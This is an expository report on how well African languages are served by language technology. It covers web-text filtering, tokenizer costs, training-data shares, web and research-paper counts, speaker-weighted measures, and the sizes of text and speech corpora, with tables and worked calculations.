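Strict filtering removes many of these errors, but it can also remove genuine pages. AfirkaLLM, a project to build datasets and models for 40 African languages, started with a shortlist of 892,000 web pages. It kept a page only if AfroLID and GlotLID assigned it the same language, which left 109,062 pages, or about 12 per cent.

Some of the rejected pages may well have been in African languages. If GlotLID correctly recognises a Hausa page and AfroLID does not, the rule rejects the page, and AfroLID's low score on web text suggests that the two often disagree. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues count 515 distinct languages in AfroLID, of which GlotLID covers only 401, so a page in one of the other 114 could presumably never pass. Speakers would have to read a sample of the rejected pages to find out how much genuine text the rule discarded.

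Length is another common test. Data Science for Social Impact also gathered about 26.6 million documents from open collections, including Wikipedia. It removed roughly 9 million for being too short and another 1 million as exact duplicates, leaving 16.5 million. Many short documents are only menus or captions, but a length rule also removes brief posts and comments, where people tend to write much as they speak.

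Filters meant to remove English can also remove other languages. Volunteers had accidentally labelled some English lines as other languages, so Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used a tool to remove those lines. The tool wrongly flagged so many lines of Shona, Southern Sotho and Nigerian Pidgin as English that they exempted all three languages from the filter. A developer who did not check the results would have deleted much of the Pidgin.

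### What happens when software cuts text into tokens?

Once a Hausa page has passed the filters, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list. University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) explains that the software that makes this list usually starts with bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together in a sample. After many thousands of merges, common English words become single tokens, while words that are rare in the sample remain in pieces. A basic English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and an Amharic character three, so with few merges, Arabic or Amharic text breaks into more pieces than text in basic English letters.

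The sentence "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please" takes 13 tokens in English with either GPT-4's or GPT-5's tokenizer. In Modern Standard Arabic, the written form used across North Africa, it takes 34 tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer and 19 with GPT-5's, which has a token list twice as long.

AI companies usually charge by the token, and models generate text one token at a time. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the Arabic sentence therefore costs about 2.6 times as much as the English one and, at the same speed per token, takes that much longer to generate. It also uses more of the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. A window of 128,000 tokens would hold about 9,800 copies of the English sentence but only 3,800 of the Arabic one. With GPT-5's tokenizer, it would hold about 6,700 copies of the Arabic sentence, which would cost about 1.5 times as much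 as the English one.

*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured 20 African languages, including Afrikaans and Nigerian Pidgin. The table gives tokens per 100 words for some of them, based on the same translated sentences. Gemma 4 is a Google model.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 123 | 122 | 123 |
| Hausa | 214 | 164 | 185 |
| Swahili | 249 | 187 | 208 |
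| Yoruba | 314 | 226 | 255 |
| Zulu | 358 | 275 | 318 |
| Amharic | 1,192 | 897 | 304 |

With GPT-5's tokenizer, a 128,000-token context window holds about 105,000 words of English, 78,000 of Hausa and 14,000 of Amharic. Somide also estimates the annual bill for a service that handles a million queries a month, each with 1,000 words of input and 1,000 of output. At the GPT-5 prices used in the study, the bill comes to about $183,000 in English, $247,000 in Hausa and $1.35 million in Amharic.

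Somide treats these ratios as the extra tokens needed to express the same meaning, but they compare tokens per word, and languages need different numbers of words to say the same thing. Zulu, for example, expresses "I love you" in one word, *ngiyakuthanda*. If a passage takes 100 words in English and 70 in Zulu, GPT-5's tokenizer would need about 122 tokens for the English and 193 for the Zulu. That is 1.6 times as many, whereas the per-word figures suggest 2.3 times. For languages that use more words than English, the per-word figures would understate the difference. The large penalty for Amharic is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain, and small differences between languages such as Hausa and Swahili mean little.

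A better tokenizer can greatly reduce the number of tokens a language needs. Gemma 4's tokenizer uses about a third as many tokens for Amharic as GPT-5's, although it uses more for the other four African languages in the table. N'Ko, a script used for Bambara and related West African languages, takes nearly 11 tokens per word with either tokenizer. A longer list of tokens helps a language only if the list includes pieces of that language.

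If the list's length is fixed, improving a tokenizer for one language usually makes it worse for another. In *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) tested this with lists of the same length as GPT-4o's. They tripled the sample text for 44 languages in which their tokenizer still needed more tokens than GPT-4o's. It then overtook GPT-4o's in 33 more languages but fell behind in 8 where it had been ahead, including Greek and Korean. Another of their tokenizers, with a list more than twice as long, needed fewer tokens than GPT-4o's in 203 of 204 languages. These tests measured only token counts, and the team had not yet trained a language model with the tokenizers.

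The evidence is mixed on whether extra tokens also make a model less accurate. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages and found that accuracy tended to fall as the number of tokens per word rose. Somide found no relationship between the token penalty and GPT-4o's accuracy across 15 languages. These results conflict less than they seem to, because *The Token Tax* found no statistically significant relationship for GPT-4o either, after correcting for the number of tests. It ran 50 analyses, one for each combination of model and subject, and only 12 remained significant after that correction.

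Neither study can separate the effect of tokens from that of training data, because a language with little text also tends to get few tokens of its own. Comparing Wolof with Swahili suggests that data matters more. Wolof needs fewer tokens per word, yet GPT-4o averaged 37 per cent in Wolof and 74 per cent in Swahili. In *Tokenizers for African Languages*, Ndomba, Mswahili and Jeong compared tokenizers trained on many African languages with global ones on two text-sorting tasks, and found that the African tokenizers improved results by only 1.4 to 1.7 per cent on average.

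Doubling the number of tokens would roughly double the cost of training, because developers normally train on passages of a fixed length. Lundin and colleagues also write that it quadruples the cost, but that would be true only of the part of the calculation that compares every token in a passage with every other, and only if each passage became twice as long.

### Training shares and tests

A language's influence on a model also depends on its share of the training text. Data Science for Social Impact collected 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages, less than 1 per cent of what general-purpose models train on. About half of those tokens are in Afrikaans and Swahili, while 173 of the languages have under a million tokens each and together make up 0.1 per cent of the collection.

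Developers can even out languages' shares of training by repeating text from the smaller ones. A common method raises each language's token count to a power below 1 and sets its share in proportion to the result. Suppose one language has 1,000 million tokens and another has 1 million. If shares matched the amount of text, the smaller language would get 0.1 per cent of training. With a power of one half, the shares follow the square roots of the counts, a ratio of about 31.6 to 1, and the smaller language gets about 3 per cent. If the total amount of training stays the same, the model trains on each of that language's texts about 31 times as often. Repetition helps up to a point, but it adds no new words or subjects, and the model may start to memorise the texts.

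A weak result may then go unnoticed because there is no suitable test. Somide had to leave Nigerian Pidgin out of the main comparison because the set of translated sentences did not include it. Somide also could not measure Hausa in Arabic script because none of the study's three collections had any. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues point out that nobody can properly test a detector on many of the smallest languages because the only available text is what it trained on. GlotLID scored 93.0 on Bible translations, but that is probably weak evidence of how well it handles other writing in those languages.

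### Languages used mainly in speech

Text pipelines miss most of what people say in languages they seldom write. Nigerian Pidgin is one of the most widely spoken languages in Africa, but CommonLID contains only two short lines of it, compared with 16,455 lines of Hausa. The difference depends partly on which volunteers took part and what the detectors had already found. Zulu has only four lines, even though it has an established written standard.

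Recordings on the web do not by themselves make up for scarce text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues worked from files that contain only the text of each web page. If a Hausa radio station posts an hour-long programme, such a file would include the title and the menu, which may be in English, but none of the speech. The speech in Nigeria's Yoruba and Hausa films would be missing too.

Speech recognition could turn these recordings into text once developers have enough transcripts to train it, but accurate recognition is also difficult. *Bridging Gaps in Natural Language Processing for Yorùbá* (2025), a review of a decade of research, lists tone identification among the main problems in recognising Yoruba speech. A transcript with the wrong tones on its syllables will have some of the same ambiguities as text typed without marks. Yoruba speakers also switch between languages, which makes it harder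 to assign a recording or a line of text to a single language.

### The feedback loop

Poor tools may also reduce the supply of new text. If Hausa software works badly, people may turn to English software and write less Hausa online, leaving developers with less text for building future tools. The evidence is much stronger for some steps in this loop than for others.

The link between scarce text and weak tools is best documented for language detectors. A weak detector finds little text in a language, and the shortage makes it hard to train or test a better one. For example, when Ortiz Suarez and colleagues were building CommonLID, some volunteers came to annotation events ready to work on their own languages but had few documents to label, because existing detectors had found little text in those languages.

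Some evidence also suggests that adding text in a language reduces the number of tokens needed to process it. Meta trained Llama 4 with a longer token list than Llama 3.1 and ten times as much text in languages other than English. Somide found that, between the two models, the average token penalty for Amharic and Tigrinya, which share the Ethiopian script, fell from 9.3 times the English rate to 3.2 times. Because Meta changed both at once, the comparison does not show how much the extra text contributed.

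The effect of keyboards is less certain. Yoruba is often written without its marks, and marked letters have long been awkward to type, but Túbòsún concedes that it is hard to measure how much the typing difficulty caused the omissions. People may also leave out marks because it is quicker, or because they mostly learned to write in English.

The claim that poor tools lead people to write less in African languages has the weakest evidence, though the whole loop depends on it. Somide says that high token costs lead developers in Lagos, Nairobi and Addis Ababa to switch to English, but offers no survey or count to support this. None of the studies discussed here followed people over time to see whether bad software changed the language they wrote in. Many Africans would write in English or French anyway, because they learned to write in that language at school or need it for work, so better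 software might change their habits only slightly. The recent rise in African languages' share of Common Crawl doesn't show that people are writing more in them, because it followed the campaign to add pages.

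## How do counts of mentions and resources measure the divide?

A web page mentions a language if it names the language, and uses the language if its text is written in it. An English page that teaches Hausa greetings mentions Hausa, while a Hausa football report uses the language and may never name it. Researchers have tried to measure the digital language divide by counting both kinds of page, as well as search results, websites and research papers. Names are easy to search for, so counting mentions takes little work and can cover many languages, but a page that only mentions a language gives its speakers nothing to read in it.

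### The 2003 web surveys

In 2003 the linguists Diki-Kidiri and Edema searched more than 3,000 websites for 64 widely spoken African languages. They separated sites that were only about a language from sites that used it to communicate. Many sites were about African languages, but most had very little text in those languages.

In Maaya Network's *Net.lang Towards the Multilingual Cyberspace* (2012), a book on languages online, Daniel Prado reports that 3.22 per cent of 1,374 sites, or about 44, used an African language as their language of communication. The 1,374 sites all had something to do with African languages, though Prado calls them "African sites". The figure therefore does not directly measure the share of African websites in general that used an African language. That share may well have been lower, since a bank or an airline has less reason to write in Lingala than a site about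 Lingala does.

Van der Veken and de Schryver published a companion study of Hausa, Somali, Lingala and isiXhosa. Such case studies can't give a figure for the whole continent, but they give researchers more time to read each page and decide whether it really uses the language.

The result for the continent also depends on whether Afrikaans counts as African. The linguist Chaudenson said at a conference that the languages of sub-Saharan Africa were almost entirely absent from the web, except for Afrikaans, an "offshoot" of Dutch. The definition used here excludes Afrikaans, so his exception does not apply.

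### Why search results are a poor count

The number of search results for a word is only a rough measure of a language's presence online. The search engine estimates the number from part of its index, and the same search can give a different total on another day or from another place. The total can also include many copies of the same page.

Short, common words work poorly for such a search because other languages often have them too. *Da* means "and" or "with" in Hausa, but it is also an everyday word in Italian and Portuguese. A rarer word avoids most of these false matches, but the researcher then has to know what share of Hausa pages contain it. Suppose a Hausa word gets 5,000 results. If one Hausa page in ten contains it, there are about 50,000 Hausa pages, but if one in twenty does, there are about 100,000. Estimating that share requires a good sample of Hausa web pages, which the researcher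 doesn't have. Spelling also causes errors, since a search for *ƙasa* may miss pages whose authors typed *kasa*.

Searching by language instead of by word was not possible for most African languages. Prado reports that in March 2011 Google could restrict results to about fifty languages, thirty of them European and one African. The list included Icelandic, with 240,000 speakers, but not Hausa, Yoruba or Fulani.

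There is also no reliable total to compare a number of results with. In another chapter of the Maaya Network book, Yoshiki Mikami and Shigeaki Kodama report that estimates of the web's size rose from 320 million pages in 1997 to 8 billion in 2002. Google announced in 2008 that it had found a trillion web addresses, and then stopped giving figures. Mikami and Kodama collected the African and Asian pages directly but used Google's page counts for Europe, where they had no data of their own. Their comparison of African and European domains therefore mixes two methods, which could account for part of the difference.

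### Counting pages by language

Mikami and Kodama's project, the Language Observatory, collected web pages with a crawler and used software to identify each page's language. For Africa, it covered countries' national domains, such as .ke for Kenya and .sn for Senegal. In November 2009, it collected 38.7 million pages from these domains.

| Language | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30,327,396 | 78.40% |
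| French | 2,737,455 | 7.08% |
| Afrikaans | 660,510 | 1.71% |
| Arabic | 592,746 | 1.53% |
| Chinese | 391,745 | 1.01% |
| Portuguese | 348,131 | 0.90% |
| Russian | 307,178 | 0.79% |
| Spanish | 276,126 | 0.71% |
| Japanese | 158,992 | 0.41% |
| Others | 879,605 | 2.27% |
| Not identified | 2,005,311 | 5.18% |

None of the languages named in the table is native to Africa. Even if every page in the last two rows had been in an African language, African languages would have made up only 7.5 per cent of the total. Their true share must have been far smaller, because "others" must also include German, Italian and every remaining language. The table seems to list the languages with the most pages, in which case African domains had more pages in Japanese than in Swahili, Hausa or Amharic.

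The small numbers are also the least certain. The project's software recognised 184 languages with an average accuracy of 94 per cent. If it mislabelled 1 per cent of the English pages, it would have added about 303,000 pages to the counts for other languages, a third as many as the whole "others" row contains. The software had learned each language from a translation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a text of fewer than 2,000 words. For the group of scripts that includes Amharic's, the United Nations website offered the translations only as images or PDF files, so volunteers had to convert them to text. Mikami and Kodama left out some languages for which they found no volunteer.

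National domains are also an imperfect sample of African websites. They leave out African companies and newspapers with .com addresses, and they include foreign sites that have bought an African address, which may explain some of the Chinese, Russian and Japanese text.

Prado writes that the Language Observatory reported a decline of native languages on the African web after a recovery that lasted until 2005. Mikami and Kodama warn that their yearly surveys collected different numbers of pages and cannot be compared directly. The reported decline is therefore weak evidence of any real change. For example, a crawl that reached more of South Africa's large English-language sites would lower the measured share of African languages even if nobody had taken down a page.

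Mikami and Kodama also used a diversity index devised by the sociologist Stanley Lieberson, which gives the chance that two speakers picked at random have different languages. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squares of each language's share. Four languages with a quarter of the speakers each give 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75, and a single language gives 0. For the pages in the table, the index is about 0.38, mostly because of English and French. The index could rise if the African web gained pages in Russian, even if it gained none in Yoruba. Mikami and Kodama therefore plotted the index against the share of pages in local languages.

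Researchers can check for particular articles without knowing the size of the web. Mikami and Kodama's team looked up 100 science and engineering terms, such as "nitrogen", in the different language editions of Wikipedia. English had all 100. They report an average of 30 terms for European languages, 18 for Asian ones and 7 for African ones, but these averages conflict with their breakdown, in which each of the eight African languages had at least ten terms. Both sets of figures put the three continents in the same order. The check shows only that an article exists, so a one-line entry on nitrogen counts as much as a full one.

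### Counting whole websites

The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity on the Internet now has access to a much larger source, the database of the company Dataprovider.com. It covers about 873 million websites, some 80 per cent of the number counted by the internet company Netcraft. The database gives one main language for each site, often taken from the home page. *Rapport sur le multilinguisme de la Toile No 7* (Pimienta, 2025), a study funded by the International Organisation of La Francophonie, used the database to examine the national domains of 35 African countries and territories.

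In the 22 places where French matters most and whose domains are not widely sold abroad, a population-weighted average of 73 per cent of sites were mainly in French and 18 per cent in English. Local languages had 4 per cent, mostly Arabic. The highest share for any language native to Africa was 3.1 per cent, for Malagasy in Madagascar. In Senegal, French and English together accounted for 99.1 per cent of sites, leaving less than 1 per cent for Wolof and all other languages.

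Some of the database's language labels look doubtful. It lists 1.3 per cent of Rwanda's sites as Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, and Pimienta also notes sites in Zulu, Xhosa and Nyanja, which are also southern African languages. Nearly all Rwandans speak Kinyarwanda, a related Bantu language that the study does not mention, so the software probably mislabelled Kinyarwanda sites as these other languages. Such an error would not change the overall result much, but it would wrongly suggest that Rwandans have no websites in their own language.

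Pimienta's main measure is the share of sites in French divided by the share of French speakers. A value of 1 would mean that the two shares are equal. The average over the 35 domains was 3.5. Senegal's value was 7.4, with 89.4 per cent of sites in French and 12.1 per cent French speakers.

The 12.1 per cent is lower than most readers would expect because Pimienta divides the number of French speakers by the sum of the speakers of every language in the country. Someone who speaks Wolof, Pulaar and French is counted three times in that sum, which for Senegal is 38.4 million, about twice the population. Dividing the 4.64 million French speakers by the population of about 18.5 million instead gives 25 per cent, and lowers the measure from 7.4 to about 3.6. Pimienta's method is useful because the shares of all languages add up to 100 per cent, as the shares of websites do. Dividing by population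 is better for estimating what share of Senegalese can read the sites. French is heavily over-represented by either method.

Pimienta acknowledges that the company probably finds a smaller proportion of sites in Africa than in industrial countries, where it can sell its services, but argues that this should barely affect the percentages by language. That is true only if the missing sites use much the same mix of languages as the sites the company finds. Small community sites seem easier to miss and more likely to use a local language, so the study may slightly understate the share of African languages.

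Giving each site a single language label also hides any second language. If a Senegalese radio station's site has a French home page and a Wolof news section, it counts as French. Pimienta estimates that 20.5 per cent of Senegalese sites are multilingual. This estimate comes from counting sites whose code contains a tag that points to other language versions, and assuming that 40 per cent of multilingual sites have the tag. If only 20 per cent did, the estimate would double to 41 per cent. In either case, we still wouldn't know how many of the second languages were African, since many of these sites may offer only French and English.

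### Counting names in research papers

NLP papers are easier to count than web pages because most are in one free archive, the ACL Anthology. For *The State of NLP Literature*, Mohammad (2019) searched the titles of 44,896 papers in the archive for the names of 122 languages. Chinese appeared in 1,952 titles and English in 1,339, although researchers had worked on English far more than on any other language. They often leave "English" out of a title because readers will assume it. Among African languages, Amharic appeared in 19 titles, Swahili in 8 and Lingala in none.

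A title count misses any paper that names the language only in its text, so researchers may have studied Lingala even though its count is zero. The results also depend on which language names are counted. Mohammad used languages indexed by Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary. The list included Quenya, which J. R. R. Tolkien invented for his fiction, but not Hausa, so Hausa has no count.

Searching the full text finds more papers, but also many false matches. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, searched more than 60,000 papers. They looked for each language's English names, its name in the language itself, and its short codes in two standard catalogues. Some languages share their names with common English words (Even, Male, She), places (Colorado, Sydney), parts of authors' names (Ali,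 Dan, Kim) or mathematical notation (Dii). Blasi and colleagues added a step to remove such matches.

This error can affect counts for several African languages. Luo, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, shares its name with a common Chinese surname, and Ewe, spoken in Ghana and Togo, is spelled like the English word for a female sheep. Searching for language codes can produce more false matches than searching for names. The standard three-letter code for Kirundi, the main language of Burundi, is "run", and the code for Herero in Namibia is "her". An unfiltered search for "run" would wrongly count nearly every paper that describes how an experiment was run as research on Kirundi, but a strict filter may discard the few papers that are about the language.

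Even a correct match shows only that a paper mentions a language. Blasi and colleagues assume that such a paper probably involves the language, but a paper may name Yoruba once in a list of languages that it did not test. Title counts are therefore better for finding papers mainly about a language, and full-text counts are better for estimating how many papers involve it at all. Neither count shows whether the research led to software that people can use.

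### Weighting languages by their speakers

The amount of text per speaker shows how closely a language's supply of text matches its population, but the total amount is a better guide to whether developers can build a tool. A Bible translation of 800,000 words gives a language with 1,000 speakers 800 words per speaker, and a language with 50 million speakers 0.016. The first language looks 50,000 times better off, but developers have the same amount of text for both, and a translation system needs about as many example sentences for a small language as for a large one.

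Blasi and colleagues proposed a measure that starts from how well the technology works. They give each language a score between 0 and 1, by dividing a system's result in that language by the best possible result. For translation they used 70 points on a common scale as the best, the result that one system had reached between Serbian and Croatian. A translation system with 35 points in a language therefore scores 0.5. They then combine the scores into one figure for the world, and give each language *l* with *n* speakers this weight:

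weight of *l* = *n*^τ ÷ (the sum of *n*^τ over all languages)

The researcher chooses τ (tau), a number between 0 and 1. At τ = 1, a language's weight is its share of all speakers. At τ = 0, every *n*^τ equals 1, so all languages weigh the same regardless of how many speakers they have. The global score is the sum of each language's weight multiplied by its score. It would be 1 if the technology worked perfectly in every language and 0 if it worked in none.

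Take a world with three languages and two competing systems, A and B. The numbers are invented.

| Language | Speakers | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0 | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80 million | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 16 million | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Small | 4 million | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

At τ = 1, every speaker counts equally, and system A has a global score of 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.756, which is higher than system B's 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.6 + 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.524. At τ = 0, every language counts equally, so the global score is the plain average, and system B scores higher, with 0.6 to A's 0.4.

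The choice of τ also changes which language to improve first. Raising system A's score in one language to 1 would increase its global score by the gain in that language times the language's weight. At τ = 1, the increase is 0.08 for the large language, 0.128 for the medium one and 0.036 for the small one, so the medium language should come first. At τ = 0, the small language should come first, with an increase of 0.30 against 0.27 for the medium one. Values of τ between 0 and 1 are a compromise. At τ = 0.5, for example, the weights are about 0.60 for the large language, 0.27 for the medium one and 0.13 for the small one.

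Blasi and colleagues found the same shift in real data. Counting every speaker equally put Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish near the top of the languages to improve. They already had fairly good technology, but they have so many speakers that even small improvements reach many people. Counting every language equally favoured very small ones, such as Warlpiri. Amharic, Bambara, Oromo and Yoruba ranked high at values in between because they have many speakers and poor technology.

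For translation from English, the global score was 0.25 at τ = 1 and about 0.005 at τ = 0. Published results covered 101 of the world's roughly 6,500 languages, and the rest were scored as 0, the simplest way to treat them. Even perfect translation in all 101 would then give a global score of at most 0.016 at τ = 0. A language scored as 0 may still have a working tool that has no published results.

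The setting τ = 1 is more useful for widely spoken African languages because it gives Hausa more weight than Danish. But it can hide the exclusion of small languages, since technology that served only the few dozen largest languages would still score highly.

### Speaker numbers and economic weight

Blasi and colleagues also asked whether the number of research papers on a language is better predicted by how many people speak it or by how much money its speakers have. They estimated the speakers' money by giving each language a share of its country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces in a year. For example, speakers of Nahuatl make up about 1.3 per cent of Mexico's population, so they assigned Nahuatl 1.3 per cent of Mexico's GDP.

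Many languages had no papers at all, so Blasi and colleagues used a statistical model with two parts. One part allowed for the extra zeros, and the other predicted how many papers a language would have. They tried GDP, the number of speakers, or neither in each part, and compared the nine combinations by how well each predicted paper counts for languages left out of the calculation. GDP in both parts did best. Using the number of speakers in both parts scored 70 points lower than GDP, with a standard error of 13, and using neither scored 437 points lower. GDP was clearly the better predictor, but the number of speakers alone achieved about 84 per cent of GDP's improvement over using neither.

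The two predictors overlap because Blasi and colleagues calculated a language's GDP from its number of speakers, so GDP mainly adds information about the country's average wealth. They also assumed that speakers of every language in a country are equally rich, which gives a Nigerian farmer who speaks only Hausa the same income as an English-speaking lawyer in Lagos. Their investigation, which they call preliminary, shows that across the world's languages the number of papers on a language is more closely related to its GDP than to its number of speakers, but this does not mean that a richer Hausa-speaking population would bring more research on Hausa. Wealthier countries also tend to have more universities and more written text, and the model did not separate these from income.

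### The choices behind a map

A map of the divide needs a single number for each language or country, and that number depends on several choices, including which speakers to count. By the speaker estimates given earlier, Mohammad's 19 titles for Amharic come to 0.24 per million speakers, about three times the 0.08 for Swahili, which has 8 titles. Counting only first-language speakers reverses the ranking. Swahili then has 2 titles per million and Amharic 0.5, because only about 4 million people grew up speaking Swahili.

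People who have no other well-served language arguably need tools the most. Blasi and colleagues rank languages by number of speakers in a table on translation, but the count seems to leave out people who also know English, since it gives German only 30.4 million speakers. Swahili ranks ninth, with 89.2 million speakers and two published results, one in each direction. German ranks twenty-third and has 58 results. The mismatch would look smaller if the table counted all German speakers.

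Language codes can cause errors that no reader of the map would notice. In the standard list of codes, "swa" covers Swahili as a whole, "swh" covers its main coastal form and "swc" covers the Swahili of the Congo. If a table of speakers uses "swa" and a list of datasets uses "swh", software that matches the two by code will find no data for Swahili. Adding the speaker figures for "swa" and "swh" counts many people twice. Blasi and colleagues used the single code "swa" and added up the speakers of all variants. This avoids both errors but assumes that one standard form serves everyone. Their own dialect results cast some doubt on that assumption. In a test of software that answers spoken questions, the software served speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania about 10 per cent worse than those in Kenya.

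Deciding which languages count as local can also reverse a ranking. In Pimienta's table, Portuguese counts as a local language, so 89.1 per cent of Angola's websites are in a local language, against 3.1 per cent of Madagascar's. If Portuguese counts as a colonial-era language instead, Angola's share is at most 0.7 per cent, below Madagascar's.

Colouring whole countries on a map causes further problems, because most African countries have many languages and many languages cross borders. If a map credits each country with all the resources of every language spoken there, Nigeria gets all the world's English text and looks as well supplied as Britain. The map would also count Swahili's 127,000 Wikipedia articles four times, once each for Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for an apparent total of 508,000.

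Averaging scores across a country's languages has a different flaw because it ignores how many people speak each one. Suppose a tool scores 0.8 in Swahili, 0.4 in Kinyarwanda and 0 in every other African language. Tanzania has 118 indigenous languages, so its average would be 0.8 ÷ 118, or about 0.007, while Rwanda, where nearly everyone speaks Kinyarwanda, would have about 0.4. A map of these averages would make Tanzania look almost the same as a country where the tool works in no local language, although most Tanzanians could use it in Swahili. A map that used the score for each country's most widely understood African language would put Tanzania well ahead of Rwanda, but it would leave out Tanzanians who speak no Swahili.

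## How much text, speech and labelled data do African languages have?

Two recent collections of text in African languages contain about 19 billion tokens each. The amounts vary widely between languages, and a language with plenty of text may have little recorded speech. In one of the collections, Amharic has 2.9 billion tokens of text and 238 hours of speech, while Luganda has 121 million tokens and 1,728 hours.

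### Text on the web

The table below gives five recent counts of text. The Common Crawl figure and AfirkaLLM's total come from Data Science for Social Impact. Azime and colleagues counted Wikipedia articles and documents in FineWeb-2, a cleaned collection of non-English web text. The last row comes from *The African Languages Lab* (Issaka, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a dataset built by a group based mostly at American universities.

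| Collection | Date of data | Unit | African languages | Includes Arabic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | January 2026 | Web pages | 0.057% | Almost certainly not |
| Wikipedia | June 2025 | Articles | Under 5% | Yes, some dialects |
| FineWeb-2 | 2025 | Non-English documents | Under 0.5% | Yes, some dialects |
| AfirkaLLM | 2026 | Tokens | 18.6 billion | Probably not |
| African Languages Lab | 2025 | Tokens | 19.0 billion | Yes, 2.4 billion |

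Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl has 2.16 billion pages. If the January share still held, about 1.2 million of them would be in African languages. Danish would have about 9.5 million at its 2025 share.

The archive's language labels miss some African-language text. According to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, each page counts towards only one language, the first that the CLD2 detector returns. A short Hausa article surrounded by English menus may therefore count as English. Data Science for Social Impact counts 28 African languages that the archive recognises, one fewer than the January count given earlier. Pages in the other 2,000 or so languages count as another language or as unknown.

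Although Data Science for Social Impact does not say so, the 0.057 per cent cannot include Arabic, because Arabic alone accounts for more than half a per cent of the archive.

The share in FineWeb-2 may be several times higher, partly because the collection leaves out English, which makes up over 40 per cent of Common Crawl. Without English pages, the 0.057 per cent would rise to about 0.1 per cent. FineWeb-2 also uses a detector that can identify many more languages, and Azime and colleagues include Arabic dialects in their African total, with Moroccan Arabic having the most documents. Even so, that total is fewer than about 23 million documents, compared with 332 million in French and 605 million in Russian.

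### Two collections of about 19 billion tokens

Five languages supply two-thirds of the tokens in AfirkaLLM's text, and Afrikaans and Swahili alone supply about half. Of the 173 languages with fewer than a million tokens, 86 have fewer than ten thousand. Ten thousand tokens is roughly 5,000 words of Hausa, the length of a long magazine article.

The African Languages Lab has a similar total but different leading languages. An earlier version of the same paper, *The African Languages Lab* (Wang, Ajibola and colleagues, 2025), lists all 40 languages, and the table shows some of them.

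| Language | Tokens (millions) | Hours of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2,945 | 238 |
| Arabic | 2,400 | 2,722 |
| Yoruba | 2,363 | 128 |
| Afrikaans | 2,295 | 138 |
| Hausa | 1,539 | 239 |
| Tigrinya | 916 | 1 |
| Swahili | 700 | 1,115 |
| Zulu | 554 | 83 |
| Kinyarwanda | 283 | 3,839 |
| Luganda | 121 | 1,728 |
| Fon | 77 | 19 |
| Fang | 0.02 | None |

Swahili has five times as much text in AfirkaLLM, at about 3.5 billion tokens. Amharic and Yoruba together have 5.3 billion tokens in the Lab's dataset, but the three largest languages in AfirkaLLM after Afrikaans and Swahili together have only about 3.1 billion.

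This is partly because the two groups collected different kinds of text. AfirkaLLM mainly combines existing collections of web pages and other documents, including FineWeb-2 and Wikipedia. Another source is WURA, a web corpus in which Afrikaans and Swahili also have the most text, according to the token counts in *Lugha-Llama* (2025). The Lab combined translations that volunteers made on its phone app with existing collections of sentence pairs, such as film subtitles and sentences that software had matched across web pages. Several of these collections draw on the same web pages, so some sentences may be counted twice.

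AfirkaLLM appears to exclude Arabic. Moroccan Arabic has more documents than Afrikaans in FineWeb-2, one of AfirkaLLM's main sources, so it should rank near the top of AfirkaLLM if it were included. But no language other than Afrikaans and Swahili can make up more than about a sixth of the total.

Tokenizers could explain some of the Lab's ranking. GPT-4's tokenizer splits an Amharic word into about 12 tokens and a Swahili word into about 2.5. If the Lab used a similar tokenizer, Swahili would rank ahead of Amharic in words, with about 281 million to Amharic's 247 million. With Gemma 4's tokenizer, the same token counts would mean 969 million words of Amharic and 337 million of Swahili. Tigrinya, which uses the same script as Amharic, also ranks surprisingly high for a language with about a tenth as many speakers as Swahili.

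The Lab's total falls to 14.3 billion without Arabic, Afrikaans and Krio (an English-based creole of Sierra Leone). Adding the two collections' totals would overstate the supply of text because both draw heavily on the web. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models for 20 African languages on about 26 billion tokens, but that figure includes mathematics and computer code.

Counts for a single language vary even more. For *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe*, Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues (2026) searched data repositories, research papers and websites for material in these two West African languages. They report about 7 million words of available text in Hausa and about 170,000 in Fongbe, also called Fon, which has about 2 million speakers in Benin. The Hausa figures in their breakdown add up to only about 4 million, although some of these figures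 are minimums.

The Lab reports 1.5 billion tokens of Hausa and 77 million of Fongbe, which would be hundreds of millions and tens of millions of words, respectively. The survey's totals leave out CC-100, a large web corpus that includes Hausa, because the survey's entry for it gives no word count. That omission could explain much of the difference between the Lab's and the survey's totals for Hausa. The source of so much Fongbe text is less clear, and some of the Lab's text may be repeated or in the wrong language. Someone who reads Fongbe would need to check a sample to find out.

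Developers cannot legally use all the text they find. About 134,000 of the 170,000 Fongbe words come from the Jehovah's Witnesses website, whose terms of use prohibit machine learning. That leaves about 35,000 words.

### Tokens per speaker

The choice of which speakers to count matters a lot for AfirkaLLM's two largest languages, Swahili and Afrikaans. Swahili makes up 18.8 per cent of the collection's 18.6 billion tokens, or about 3.5 billion. Data Science for Social Impact does not give a separate figure for Afrikaans, but if the two languages together make up half the collection, Afrikaans has about 5.8 billion.

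| Language | Speakers counted | Number of speakers | Tokens per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | First- and second-language, high estimate | 150 million | 23 |
| Swahili | First- and second-language, Ethnologue | 95 million | 37 |
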